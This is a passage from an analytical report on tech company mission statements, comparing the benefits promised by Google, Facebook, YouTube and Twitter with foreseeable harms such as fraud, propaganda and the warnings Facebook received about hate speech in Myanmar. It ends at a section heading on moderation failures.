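# Mission statements of tech companies: the benefits promised, the harms that followed and what was foreseeable

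## What a benefit claim is, and how to tell whether its failure was foreseeable

A mission statement is a company's short public account of why it exists and whom it serves. Technology companies have long used theirs to promise that their products will improve the world. Google, founded in 1998, made this promise about search, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter later made it about sharing and connection. In his 2012 letter to prospective investors, Mark Zuckerberg described Facebook as a company built around a social mission. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter are platforms, meaning that their content or trade comes mainly from their users. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models, now make similar promises about AI.

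The platforms brought benefits, and billions of people use them. Their growth also brought large-scale fraud, propaganda and harassment, and a long dispute over what the companies knew in advance and how they acted on it. Settling that dispute in a particular case requires establishing what the company promised and judging what it could have foreseen, without assuming that harm was foreseeable because it happened.

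### The theory inside a promise

A benefit claim is a statement that a product or company will make users or society better off. Many mission statements contain one, but it can also appear in an investor letter or launch speech. Some benefit claims are too vague to test. Ackoff (1987), in *Mission statements*, complained of "pious platitudes" and asked how a company could find out whether it had reached the highest quality. David and David (2003), in *It's time to redraft your mission statement*, are more favourable and argue that a well-made mission statement improves performance. They define mission statements as "enduring statements of purpose" that set one organisation apart from others like it.

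"Connecting people is good" contains a causal theory, though it too looks like a platitude. A company builds a tool, and people use it to find and write to each other (who acts). More people are then in touch with more people, more often (what changes). Those people are better off, and so, perhaps, is their society (who gains). Each step depends on other assumptions. The tool has to create new contact rather than move existing contact over from the telephone. Both sides have to want the contact and use it in ways that don't hurt other people. Because the company cannot observe well-being directly, it also has to trust that well-being rises with engagement, meaning the user activity a platform measures, such as time spent, clicks, comments and shares. The claim also doesn't exclude harmful connections, such as a recruiter for a violent group finding a willing teenager.

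Such a promise can fail in three ways. The benefit may never arrive, as when someone collects 500 online friends and is as lonely as before. It may arrive along with harm, as when a site helps a woman find her old schoolfriends but also helps a violent former partner find her. Or it may reach some people while others are harmed, as when advertisers gain cheap access to customers and a swindler among the advertisers empties some customers' savings accounts. These failures call for different evidence. To learn whether a site relieves loneliness, a researcher has to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. To find people who are harmed while others benefit, the researcher has to look beyond the average user, who may be doing well.

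Companies have reasons to make benefit claims, whether or not the claims are true. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Intent* (2026) describes an online experiment with 1,399 Americans, in which two firms took the same environmentally beneficial action and earned the same money. The chief executive's stated motive still affected how much participants would pay to invest, which the researchers call an "intention premium". Such claims can also make a later fall in share price worse. According to research described by Clemson News, share prices fell 1.5% overnight after news of misconduct at companies that had advertised their virtue heavily, against 0.4% at companies that had done so less or not at all. Companies also change their wording to suit the audience. University of New Mexico's *When politics shape corporate culture* (2025) reports research by Kateryna Holland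 and Esther Im, who found that large American companies talk differently about their values as presidential administrations change, which is hard to reconcile with the word "enduring".

### Misuse and design harm

A bad actor is someone who uses a product to harm others, such as a scammer, trafficker or propagandist. Misuse is the harm that a bad actor does through a product that works as built. Design harm comes from ordinary use of the product and doesn't require a bad actor.

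A hypothetical website lets neighbours lend each other tools under the motto "Every street a community". Each listing shows the lender's street and the dates when the lender will be away. Burglars read the listings and break into the empty houses, which is misuse. The site also puts the most-borrowed tools at the top of its search results, so the most worn-out saws go to the largest number of new borrowers, and one of them loses a finger. This injury is a design harm, because the ranking did what its engineers wanted and nobody meant any harm.

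The distinction matters for blame, but it isn't clear-cut. The burglars are responsible for the burglaries, but the company chose to print the dates. If the company could easily have hidden them, and doing so would have stopped most of the break-ins, then blaming "bad actors" is accurate but addresses only part of the complaint.

### From foreseeable to discounted

Should the company have seen the burglaries coming? That is really four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

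1. Was the harm foreseeable? It was if a careful person with the information available at the time could have expected it. When the site opened, the police had for years been telling people not to announce their holidays in public. Anyone who knew that could have guessed that burglars would read the listings.
2. Did anyone foresee it? A harm counts as foreseen if someone in the company, or someone who told the company, did expect it, and a record shows this. In March a support worker writes to her supervisor that three lenders have had break-ins on the very dates they posted. She expects more, and asks whether the site could hide the dates.
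3. Did someone able to act know? The supervisor cannot change the site. In May he forwards the message to the head of product, who can, and she replies to it.
4. Did she discount it? She did if she gave the harm less weight than the evidence then called for. By June she has a count: lenders who post dates suffer break-ins at three times the rate of otherwise similar lenders who don't. She also has a test in which hiding the dates cut the number of loans by 4%. She leaves the dates up and asks for another review in a year.

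People will argue most about the last step, because it requires judging how much weight the evidence deserved as well as establishing who read what. Suppose the head of product had known only of three break-ins among 200,000 lenders, with nothing to compare them to. It would then have been reasonable to ask for a count before changing anything, and the next month's burglaries would be foreseen but not discounted. The same would be true if she had hidden the dates at once and the burglars had switched to studying lenders' holiday photographs.

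A recorded warning also doesn't prove by itself that the harm was foreseeable. Someone who predicts every disaster will predict the real one too, so the reasons behind a warning matter as much as its existence. (Courts often ask something else again, whether a company's public statements deceived people, and they have their own tests for that.)

### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone who asks these questions about a real company already knows the outcome, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias experimentally in 1975, and his original paper is reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

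Fischhoff gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as Britain's campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them for the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that reported a different outcome as fact, so three of those groups read something false. He ran the experiment six times with 80 to 100 students each time, using four different events in all. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than the uninformed students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one run, uninformed students gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%.

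The news also changed what the students took to be evidence. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this detail among the most important in the passage, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less.

Trying to disregard the outcome barely reduced the bias. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it, and they still inflated its probability by 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed what other, uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an outcome inflated their guesses by 8.7 points. The third task resembles that of a journalist or juror judging what an executive must have seen. Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, also had people predict the results of President Nixon's 1972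 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving events they believed had occurred higher probabilities than they actually had. A dated email is therefore much stronger evidence than a former employee's sincere recollection of having known all along.

The size of the effect is still unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. Chen and colleagues replicated the result in 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). Attempts in 2024 and 2025 did not replicate it.

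People can also be right to change their minds after the event, because an outcome can teach them something true about how the world works. *Hindsight bias*, a later reflection by Fischhoff, separates this "genuine learning" from the bias. His work was strongly influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which traced how hindsight led people to blame the American naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote. For the tool-lending site, the noise is the rest of the support worker's inbox. If 40 other messages that spring each predicted a different disaster that never came, hers was harder to pick out than it looks now.

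### Why people miss consequences

Hindsight makes observers too harsh, but people do overlook consequences they could have seen. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of their actions. The first is ignorance, when nobody has the knowledge or gathering it would take more time than the decision allows. The second is error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. The third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider the others. Basic values can have the same effect, because someone who thinks an action is right in itself may not consider its consequences. The last reason is that making a prediction public can change the behaviour it describes, so that the prediction doesn't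 come true.

Of these, only ignorance excuses much, because it makes the harm unforeseeable. Immediate interest is the most awkward for a company, because it affects people who already have the facts. The head of product can read about the break-ins and the 4% fall in loans on the same afternoon. Even if she isn't cynical, she may give the loans too much weight, because the fall will show up in her figures next week and the break-ins happen to other people.

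Merton's point about values applies to mission statements. An employee who believes that lending makes streets into communities will tend to count each extra loan as a good deed, so the mission and the commercial interest both encourage more lending. His point about predictions is a reason for critics to be careful. When a company heeds a warning and the harm never comes, people later see the warning as a false alarm or forget it.

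### What internal documents can prove

Showing what a company foresaw requires a record, so much depends on emails, memos and research that companies never meant to publish. The people who release these documents select them for their own purposes. A leaker copies what seems shocking. Plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain a very large number of pages, but they show the jury the ones that help their case, and the company responds with the ones that help its own. A selection made after the harm is biased by hindsight because it includes the warnings that came true and omits most of those that came to nothing.

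A memo may also be one employee's view. In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, posted a note for colleagues called "The Ugly", which BuzzFeed News published in March 2018. *We Connect People*, by Raicu, recounts that Bosworth wrote the note a day after Facebook Live captured the shooting death of a man in Chicago. He argued that anything that let Facebook connect more people more often was "de facto good". In the passages in Engadget's *Leaked Facebook memo* (2018), the possible results include someone finding love and someone dying after exposure to bullies. After the leak Bosworth said that he had not agreed with the post even when he wrote it, according to Ortutay's *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo* (2018). Zuckerberg responded that connecting people "isn't enough by itself", according to The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in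 leaked 2016 memo* (2018).

Bosworth's memo shows that the general possibility of harm was foreseen, whether he believed its argument or only wanted to start a debate. In mid-2016 a senior person at Facebook named deaths from bullying and terrorism as possible consequences of growth, and colleagues read it. His disavowal does matter to whether Facebook as a company had decided those consequences were acceptable, and the memo is much weaker evidence of that. Better evidence would be a record of the decision that included who made it and what figures they had.

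A company that studies harm leaves more evidence than one that does not. If the tool-lending site had never counted break-ins, a reporter would have had no spreadsheet to find, and the head of product could have said truthfully that she had seen no data. A rival with as many burglaries but no researchers would look better, and it would be wrong to reward it for that. If a harm was foreseeable and a company chose not to look for it, that choice is itself a reason for criticism, though the missing data cannot show that anyone foresaw the harm.

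### Whether proclaimed values predict conduct

If companies with high-minded statements generally behaved better, a mission statement would be some evidence of good faith when the documents are ambiguous. The best-known test, *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), concluded that proclaimed values "appear irrelevant" to performance. According to the 2013 working-paper version, the economists read the websites of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, between June and October 2011 and found that 85% had a section on corporate culture. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70% each. None of these values was associated with higher profitability, a higher stock-market valuation or fewer class-action lawsuits, though customer satisfaction was higher at firms that advertised integrity. The economists suggest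 that firms may write these pages for customers, or that nearly all firms claim such values because doing so on the web costs almost nothing.

Employees' views were more informative. Guiso and colleagues also had survey answers from over 400,000 full-time workers at 679 companies, who rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words". Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity had profitability 0.09 standard deviations higher and market valuation (relative to assets) 0.19 standard deviations higher. These correlations are modest, and the economists do not claim that they prove cause. Publicly traded companies scored lower on integrity than similar private ones.

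MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* compares companies' official values with 1.2 million reviews employees left on Glassdoor. The researchers ranked how much each of 444 companies stressed nine common values and how positively its employees wrote about them. They report no correlation between the two, which is slightly too strong, because a footnote gives statistically significant results for agility, innovation and respect. Still, all nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative. Fewer than 20% of internet companies listed integrity among their values, while every construction and engineering company in the sample did.

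Legal violations are a closer measure of harm to outsiders than staff opinion or profits. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business group, which committed their companies to delivering value to workers, communities and other stakeholders as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) checks the signatories against federal enforcement records. The 2023 draft compares 141 of the publicly traded signatories with peers of similar size and industry. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than these peers, and did not improve relative to them after signing.

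Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same statement. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They also had better ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of environmental, social and governance performance, and their scores for the treatment of employees and communities kept rising after they signed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found high ESG scores among the signatories, but their earlier work had found that such scores correlate with how much a company discloses voluntarily, not with its emissions or legal compliance. If that explains the signatories' scores, the enforcement records deserve more weight, because they are compiled by government agencies rather than the companies. Voluntary disclosure is a less plausible explanation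 for the withdrawals from Russia, but that difference was small.

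## 1998 to 2012: What Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter said they were for

Google's founders incorporated the company in September 1998 and had a mission statement by the following June, when they announced $25 million in funding from two venture capital firms. Willison (2009) quotes the press release, which gave Google's mission as "to organize the world's information, making it universally accessible and useful". Larry Page, one of the two founders, used the same words at the press conference and added that Google would one day use artificial intelligence and have a million computers, according to Cybercultural's *Google in 1999*. The wording had hardly changed by April 2004, when it appeared in Google's *Form S-1* (2004), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public.

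Facebook's description of itself changed much more. AdParlor, an advertising firm, lists two early versions. In 2004 the site was "an online directory that connects people through social networks at colleges", and in 2006 it was "a social utility that connects you with the people around you". By 1 February 2012, the date of Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the mission was "to make the world more open and connected". A longer version, which began with giving people "the power to share", lasted until 2017, when Facebook replaced it with one about building community, as HotHardware's *Facebook Refines Mission Statement To Bring People In The World Together* reports.

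YouTube and Twitter relied on slogans and prompts at first. YouTube launched in 2005 with the slogan "Broadcast Yourself". Twitter began in 2006 by asking users "What are you doing?" and changed the question to "What's happening?" in 2009. Twitter's fullest early statement of purpose is in a company blog post of 28 January 2011, "The Tweets Must Flow". Its stated goal was "to instantly connect people everywhere to what is most meaningful to them".

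| Company and date | Promised benefit | How it was to come about | Harm named | Bad actor named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 1999 | Information that everyone can reach and use | Google organises it | None | None |
| YouTube, 2005 | An audience for anyone | People upload their own videos | None | None |
| Twitter, 2011 | Contact with whatever matters most to each person | Short messages travel instantly | Some tweets anger people (elsewhere in the post) | Spammers (elsewhere in the post) |
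| Facebook, 2012 | A more open and connected world | People share more, with more people | None | None |

The empty cells prove little, because a ten-word mission statement has no room for exceptions and nobody expects one to mention harms. The statements differ in how easily anyone could check them. Google described a task, and an outsider could count the pages in its index or the languages it supported. Facebook's "open and connected" describes a condition of the world, and the reader has to assume that the condition is good.

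Facebook's public promise covered everyone, but its terms made exceptions for people who abused the service. In a separate statement of principles, Facebook promised that every "Person", a word it defined to include advertisers and developers, would have access to distribution on the service, and that it would not remove anyone except for reasons set out in those terms.

### Zuckerberg's letter to investors

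Companies had more room to explain their missions in the letters that went with their share offerings. In *Facebook IPO*, a letter to investors that ABC News reprinted, Zuckerberg (2012) explains how sharing was supposed to improve the world. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Zuckerberg* (2012) put the letter's length at 2,173 words and told readers they could take it as a mission statement or as "a long-winded piece of propaganda". The letter is useful because Zuckerberg set out a chain of causes, and most of the links can be checked against what Facebook knew at the time.

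In the first step of Zuckerberg's chain, Facebook gives two people tools, they share more, and they build and maintain a relationship. He had good evidence that people were using the tools: more than 800 million of them had mapped over 100 billion connections. Facebook's *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed that April, put the count above 125 billion. But the total doesn't distinguish between new friendships, old ones that the site kept alive, and classmates whom the user never wrote to.

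Zuckerberg wrote that "we believe" sharing would then produce a more open culture and "a better understanding of the lives and perspectives of others", but he gave no evidence. Facebook could have looked for some, because he also told investors that its testing system could try out thousands of versions of the site at any given time. Facebook instead reported that users produced 2.7 billion Likes and Comments a day, a number it thought gave "some insight into how engaging users find the content". The number was a reasonable guide to engagement, but it didn't measure understanding, since it would also include comments from quarrels that left people no longer speaking.

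Zuckerberg expected sharing to expose people to more diverse perspectives, but elsewhere in the filing Facebook described a system that delivered what it believed each user would find "most compelling based on their friends and interests". Whether such a system broadened or narrowed what people saw might depend on how varied their friends were. Facebook didn't offer investors any measurement of which was happening.

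For the economy, Zuckerberg reasoned that people who share more hear more opinions from those they trust. They find better products more easily, and businesses that make better products prosper. He could point to more than four million businesses with Facebook Pages and to hundreds of thousands that had built products on Facebook's developer platform. The filing adds case studies:

- A wedding photographer in Minneapolis spent $600 on ads aimed at engaged women aged 24 to 30 who lived nearby, and had a "significant increase in revenue" over 12 months.
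- More than 50,000 people redeemed a coupon from the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, and 40% of them were new customers.
- American sales of Secret, a deodorant, rose 9% in the 26 weeks after a campaign began.

These are real benefits, especially for the photographer, who could never have bought television time. They are evidence that advertising on Facebook sold things, although the company gave no comparison with similar businesses that didn't advertise there. But a good campaign for a mediocre deodorant would produce the same figures, so they aren't evidence that the better product won. One of Facebook's ad formats weakened that inference further. When a user "checked in" at a Starbucks, only some friends would normally see it, but Starbucks could pay to show it to many more of them. How many people saw a trusted friend's recommendation then depended partly on the advertiser's budget.

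The letter's boldest claims are political. Zuckerberg wrote that sharing would bring "a more honest and transparent dialogue around government", make officials more accountable, and lead to the emergence of "pro-internet" leaders in every country. As evidence, he said "we are starting to see" people make their voices heard on a new scale, which was true a year after the Arab uprisings. He concluded that these voices "cannot be ignored" and that governments would in time respond to them. But a government can also block the voices or arrest the people speaking. In the same filing, Facebook told investors that China, Iran, North Korea and Syria had restricted or were restricting access to the site.

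Finally, Zuckerberg expected new "social by design" services to help with job creation, education and health care. He described none of them.

Zuckerberg's argument doesn't mention bad actors. He came closest when he wrote that hacking "can be used for good or bad", but he was defending programmers against the word's reputation. He discussed risk in terms of the company's speed. Most growing companies, he wrote, fear mistakes more than they fear losing opportunities by moving too slowly, and Facebook's saying was "Move fast and break things." This is sensible advice for an engineer working on software, since a bad release can be withdrawn the same afternoon, but it doesn't address harm that other people have to live with.

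### How Zuckerberg described users

A single letter might be unrepresentative. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, Nicholas Proferes and Michael Zimmer studied a longer record in *Making the world more open and connected* (2018). They used the Zuckerberg Files, a University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee archive of Mark Zuckerberg's public statements, including posts, interviews and talks. They applied discourse analysis, a close reading of how language defines people, things and the relations between them, to his statements from 2004 to 2014. They found that he redefined both the company and its users as Facebook grew.

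Facebook's descriptions of itself changed in the same way. It first described itself as a college directory, where students could look each other up, and later as a "social utility", which made its users more like households with an electricity supply. By 2012 it was giving every user a chance to declare "I exist, and this is my story", and Zuckerberg wanted the world's "information infrastructure" to resemble the network of connections his company had mapped. He had repeated "open" and "connected" so often that the Los Angeles Times article *Facebook's IPO will put Zuckerberg's 'open, connected' mantra to the test* (2012) treated the pair as a catchphrase.

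The filing also describes, in plainer terms, what Facebook offered advertisers. They could reach all of its users or select some by age, location, gender or interests, and in 2011 advertising brought in 85% of the company's revenue. Both descriptions were accurate. Facebook let users tell their stories and sold advertisers access to those users, and the more people shared about themselves, the more precisely advertisers could target them.

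Research of this kind is limited as evidence of foresight because public statements record what Zuckerberg wanted people to hear. A speaker who never mentions stalkers in ten years of interviews may never have thought about them, or may have had a team working on the problem since the second year.

### Google's letter and "Don't be evil"

Larry Page wrote the letter in Google's 2004 filing on behalf of himself and his co-founder, Sergey Brin. He argued that a well-functioning society needs "abundant, free and unbiased access to high quality information", and that Google has "a responsibility to the world" because it supplies such access. He wanted the founders to keep control, through a class of shares with ten votes each, because outside pressure might make Google neglect that responsibility.

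The evidence is strongest for access. Google offered most of its services free and supported over 97 languages. The claim that its results were "unbiased and objective" was harder to establish, because any ranking involves a judgement about what matters. Page did support it with a checkable commitment that Google would not accept payment for inclusion or placement in its search results and would label its advertising clearly. The argument that Google's responsibility justified founder control is the weakest, because a founder with ten votes a share can resist investors who want to make the product safer as well as those who want to lower its quality.

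These commitments appear in the letter under the heading "Don't be evil". Page argued that a company that does good will do better in the long term, even if it gives up some short-term gains. Near the end he wrote that living up to the principle would involve "keeping user trust and not accepting payment for search results". Google earned about 95% of its revenue from advertisers, so accepting such payment was the right temptation to worry about. But the principle governs Google's own conduct, so Google does not break it when a swindler gets his page to the top of the results without paying Google. Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* widened the principle into a "moral compass" for hard choices, but did not make it a rule about what other people did with the product.

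The letter changed between the April 2004 filing and the final version. In April, Page presented Gmail, the company's new email service, simply as a free gift that would help to "bridge the digital divide". Critics were already objecting that Google matched advertisements to the content of people's emails, and the company mentioned this elsewhere in the filing. The later text, which the company hosts as Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, acknowledges the privacy concerns but treats them as a problem of perception, warning that they "could lead to negative perceptions about Google". It then says the founders believe Gmail protects privacy. Most of the other new caveats are about money, including a warning that the shares might fall in value.

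Battelle (2004), a journalist who had been through a similar exercise at *Wired* magazine, wrote that "high-minded claims" about reinventing business rarely come true and that making them is in nobody's interest. He objected to the founders' ambition but didn't predict any particular harm.

### What could go wrong, according to the filings

Both S-1 filings contain a long "risk factors" section, where the company tells investors what could hurt the business and finally mentions bad actors.

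| Abuse | What the company told investors | What it feared losing |
|---|---|---|
| Click fraud (Google) | People click on ads dishonestly, and Google regularly pays refunds | Advertisers and revenue |
| Index spam (Google) | People link groups of sites together to push them up the search results | Reputation and traffic |
| Hijacking software (Google) | Programs on users' computers redirect searches or replace the results | Reputation, traffic and advertising revenue |
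| Hateful pages (Google) | Search can help people find them | The value of the brand |
| Improper data access (Facebook) | Outsiders trick people into giving up data, or app developers mishandle what they have stored | Reputation, competitive position and legal costs |
| Spam (Facebook) | Spammers' messages "may embarrass or annoy users" | Time that users spend on the site |
| Government demands (Facebook) | Local laws may require censorship or the handing over of user information | Brand and reputation |

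Nearly every row describes a loss to the company, and users matter because they might leave. Facebook discussed the size of the harm to each user only to complain that plaintiffs in class actions demand enormous sums even when that harm is "small or non-existent".

The filings can't show how much either company cared about its users. Risk factors exist to warn people who are about to buy shares, and lawyers write them with future lawsuits in mind. A pharmaceutical company likewise describes a dangerous side effect in its filings as something that might reduce sales.

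The lists of risks in the companies' filings can show what they foresaw. The lists are long and also cover earthquakes, power cuts and the departure of key staff, so a general entry proves little. Google's entries on click fraud and index spam are much stronger evidence, because they describe abuse that was already under way and explain how it worked. Google ranked a page partly by the importance of the sites that linked to it, so people built groups of sites to link to each other. The company was paying refunds for fraudulent clicks and said it was working against both abuses. Google foresaw these harms and nothing in the filing suggests it discounted them, but they were easy to take seriously because they directly threatened its revenue.

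Google told investors that some people had "reacted negatively" to the fact that its search technology could help people find hateful pages, and that publicity about this could harm its brand. The company knew that its search could lead people to these pages, but it described the complaints as the risk.

Facebook's warning about data was the most specific of its entries. It said that some developers of apps on its platform "may store information provided by our users", and that others might get hold of this information if the developers broke Facebook's rules or had poor security. Facebook also said in the filing that developers could "only access information that our users agree to share with them". Both statements could be true, since a user could click "allow" and the developer could then misuse the data or fail to protect it. So by February 2012 Facebook had foreseen, in writing, the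 kind of misuse that would later damage it badly. The filing doesn't settle whether Facebook discounted the risk. That depends on what it knew about how often developers broke the rules, and on what it did about them.

In one entry, Facebook warned that its "cultural emphasis on moving quickly may result in unintended outcomes", which comes close to admitting that its designs could cause harm. The examples it gave were decisions that users, developers or advertisers might react badly to.

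The risk factors in Facebook's filing don't mention harassment, political propaganda or incitement to violence. The filing does mention bullying in its account of the deodorant campaign. The advertisement that accompanied the 9% rise in sales was a video of a girl apologising for having bullied others.

### What outsiders predicted

In early 2011 the political promise seemed to be coming true. Protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used Facebook and Twitter to organise and to publish pictures of police violence. Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing executive, ran a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young Egyptian killed by police, and used it to call people to the first large protest in Cairo. After President Mubarak resigned in February, Ghonim told CNN that anyone who wanted to liberate a society should give it the internet. Zuckerberg was more modest, saying at a forum in Paris in May that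 it would be arrogant for any technology company to claim a meaningful role in the protests.

*The Net Delusion*, the best-known warning, had already been published in January 2011. In it the Belarusian-born writer Evgeny Morozov attacked what he called cyber-utopianism, the belief that online communication is liberating by nature. His main target was the Western enthusiasm for Iran's "Twitter revolution" of 2009. He argued that authoritarian governments would use the same tools for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. The Iranian authorities had posted photographs of protesters online and asked the public to identify them. The Chinese government was paying people to post favourable comments posing as ordinary citizens. Secret police who once needed months to compile a list of a dissident's friends might now find it on public view.

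Mubarak's fall made Morozov's book look badly timed but didn't refute it. He had argued that whether the internet helped protesters depended on local politics and on how governments responded. Egypt's government had responded by cutting off almost all of the country's internet access in late January. The uprising showed that the tools could help people gather faster than an unprepared state could stop them, but later governments would be better prepared, as he had expected.

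A prediction is useful to a company only if it identifies something the company can change. The hope that governments would become more responsive had no deadline or measure, so no evidence could count against it. "Dictators will adapt" is almost as vague and gave engineers little to act on. But Morozov's argument about surveillance applied to particular features. Facebook required people to use their real names, which the company said encouraged trust and respect, but the rule also exposed dissidents. Facebook had faced this conflict directly in November 2010, when it briefly disabled Ghonim's page after finding that he was running it under a false name. It could have allowed exceptions for activists or hidden their lists of friends by default.

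Facebook did act when a threat was concrete enough. In January 2011 its security staff found that someone was stealing Tunisian users' passwords on a national scale by inserting code into the login page as it passed through the country's internet providers. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* that month that Facebook moved Tunisian logins to an encrypted connection within days. Facebook's staff had therefore dealt with an apparent government attack on its users a year before Zuckerberg wrote to investors about voices that governments could not ignore.

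Critics of the product's design were also fairly specific. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser reported that links from his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on those from liberal ones. Facebook could have tested how common this was with data it already held. In *Facebook democracy*, Marichal (2012) argued that the site's "architecture of disclosure" threatened public life. He too attributed the problem to the design rather than to bad actors, but his claim is harder to test.

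The warnings about propaganda were partial. Anyone who had read Morozov could expect governments to pay people to pose as ordinary users in their own countries, but neither his Chinese example nor Facebook's risk factors covered a government doing this to another country's voters. The warnings were also too general to show where violence was likely. Identifying those places required people who knew a particular country, such as those who later warned Facebook about Myanmar.

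## 2012 to 2018: Warnings from Myanmar and Facebook's response

In August 2013 Mark Zuckerberg published a paper called *Is Connectivity a Human Right?* and launched Internet.org, a partnership in which Facebook and six other technology companies promised cheap internet access for the roughly five billion people who had none. Deloitte estimated in a 2014 study, which Facebook commissioned, that if poorer regions had as much internet access as rich countries, their economies would be $2.2 trillion larger and have 140 million more jobs. Internet.org's main product, which Facebook renamed Free Basics in 2015, let people use Facebook and a small set of other sites on their phones without paying for data.

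These claims are about giving people the access they lack, but the benefits also depend on what people find online and on whether the company can deal with users who set out to hurt others. Dealing with those users takes staff who can read what they write, and Facebook had almost nobody who could read Burmese, the main language of Myanmar.

Myanmar, a mostly Buddhist country of about 53 million people, went online within a few years. SIM cards had cost hundreds of dollars under military rule. In 2014 two foreign phone companies began selling them for about $1.50, and Facebook grew from about 1.2 million users in the country that year to 18 million in 2018. For many of them, Facebook was the whole internet. They gained a good deal from it. The state had censored newspapers before publication until August 2012, and now people could read and argue about the news as it happened.

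Free Basics explains little of this growth. Facebook already had 7.5 million users in Myanmar in November 2015, and launched Free Basics there in May 2016 with MPT, the state-owned phone operator. But by then, people who knew the country had been warning Facebook about hate speech for more than three years. Many of the warnings came from local digital rights activists, who write in *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022) that Facebook neither briefed nor consulted them about the risks of Free Basics.

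### Who warned Facebook, and what followed

The Rohingya are a Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. Violence between Buddhists and Muslims broke out there in 2012 and reached other parts of the country in 2013. According to the activists, rumours on Facebook, some of them invented, set off several incidents. Over the next few years the Buddhist nationalist movement Ma Ba Tha used Facebook to recruit members, raise money and build hundreds of local chapters. It campaigned for four laws on marriage, religious conversion and population control, and all four passed in 2015.

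Most of the record below comes from the activists' account. The details of David Madden's meetings come from *As Facebook Addresses Role in Myanmar Violence, Look Back at Early Warnings* (Taddonio, 2018).

| Date | Who warned whom | The warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 and October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the Myanmar group MIDO, met Facebook policy directors at conferences in Baku and Bali | Virulent hate speech was spreading, and Facebook needed a way to take emergency reports | No reply to her group's emails |
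| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a journalist, met Elliot Schrage, vice president of communications and public policy | Communal violence and genocide were possible | Schrage referred her to the "compassion team", which worked on bullying |
| March 2014 | Matt Schissler, who worked with the local activists, briefed Facebook staff; he, Callan and Aung also spoke to the compassion team | The situation was getting worse | The team offered to translate its reporting tool, which was ready by the end of the year |
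| July 2014 | Riots in Mandalay after a false rape rumour on Facebook; two people died | Online rumours could kill | The government blocked Facebook, and Facebook's head of policy for Asia-Pacific made her first official visit |
| March 2015 | Schissler visited Facebook's headquarters | An employee asked if a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, and he said yes | Facebook translated its rules and paid for awareness campaigns |
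| May 2015 | Madden, head of the Yangon technology centre Phandeeyar, spoke at headquarters | Facebook could become what radio had been in the Rwandan genocide | An email told him that staff were taking his concerns "very seriously" |
| Early 2017 | Madden and local activists met Facebook again | Its process for handling hateful posts wasn't working | Facebook promised a substantive answer, which Madden says "never came" |
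| June 2017 | Activists met the manager in charge of urgent reports, in Yangon | They needed more contacts and faster decisions | He advised them to use the ordinary reporting tool as well |

The warnings became harder to dismiss over time. In 2012 Aung described a trend. After Mandalay, Facebook had an example in which two people died, and the government had found the link convincing enough to block the site. Madden's comparison with Rwanda in 2015 was more specific. Radio broadcasts there had urged Hutu listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours in 1994, so he was describing how mass killing could be incited, as well as the outcome. When Andrew Bosworth wrote "The Ugly" a year later, people at headquarters already knew that connecting people could get them killed.

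Facebook's answers stayed much the same. The activists told the company repeatedly that they were dealing with organised groups with a political agenda. Its staff replied that users lacked digital literacy or weren't reporting enough, and nearly everything they offered aimed to improve the behaviour of ordinary users. Callan told Reuters in 2018 that Schrage had also put her in touch with Internet.org, Facebook's project to expand internet access, but with nobody who could deal with the actual problem.

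On 25 August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked police and army posts, the military began an offensive that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Two weeks later, Victoire Rio of Phandeeyar emailed Facebook that a campaign on Messenger, its chat service, could set off violence across the country. She got little response, though in December Facebook staff told her that her warnings had reached Zuckerberg. The following spring, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that Facebook's systems had detected the messages and stopped them. The activists replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and he apologised.

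### Why moderation failed

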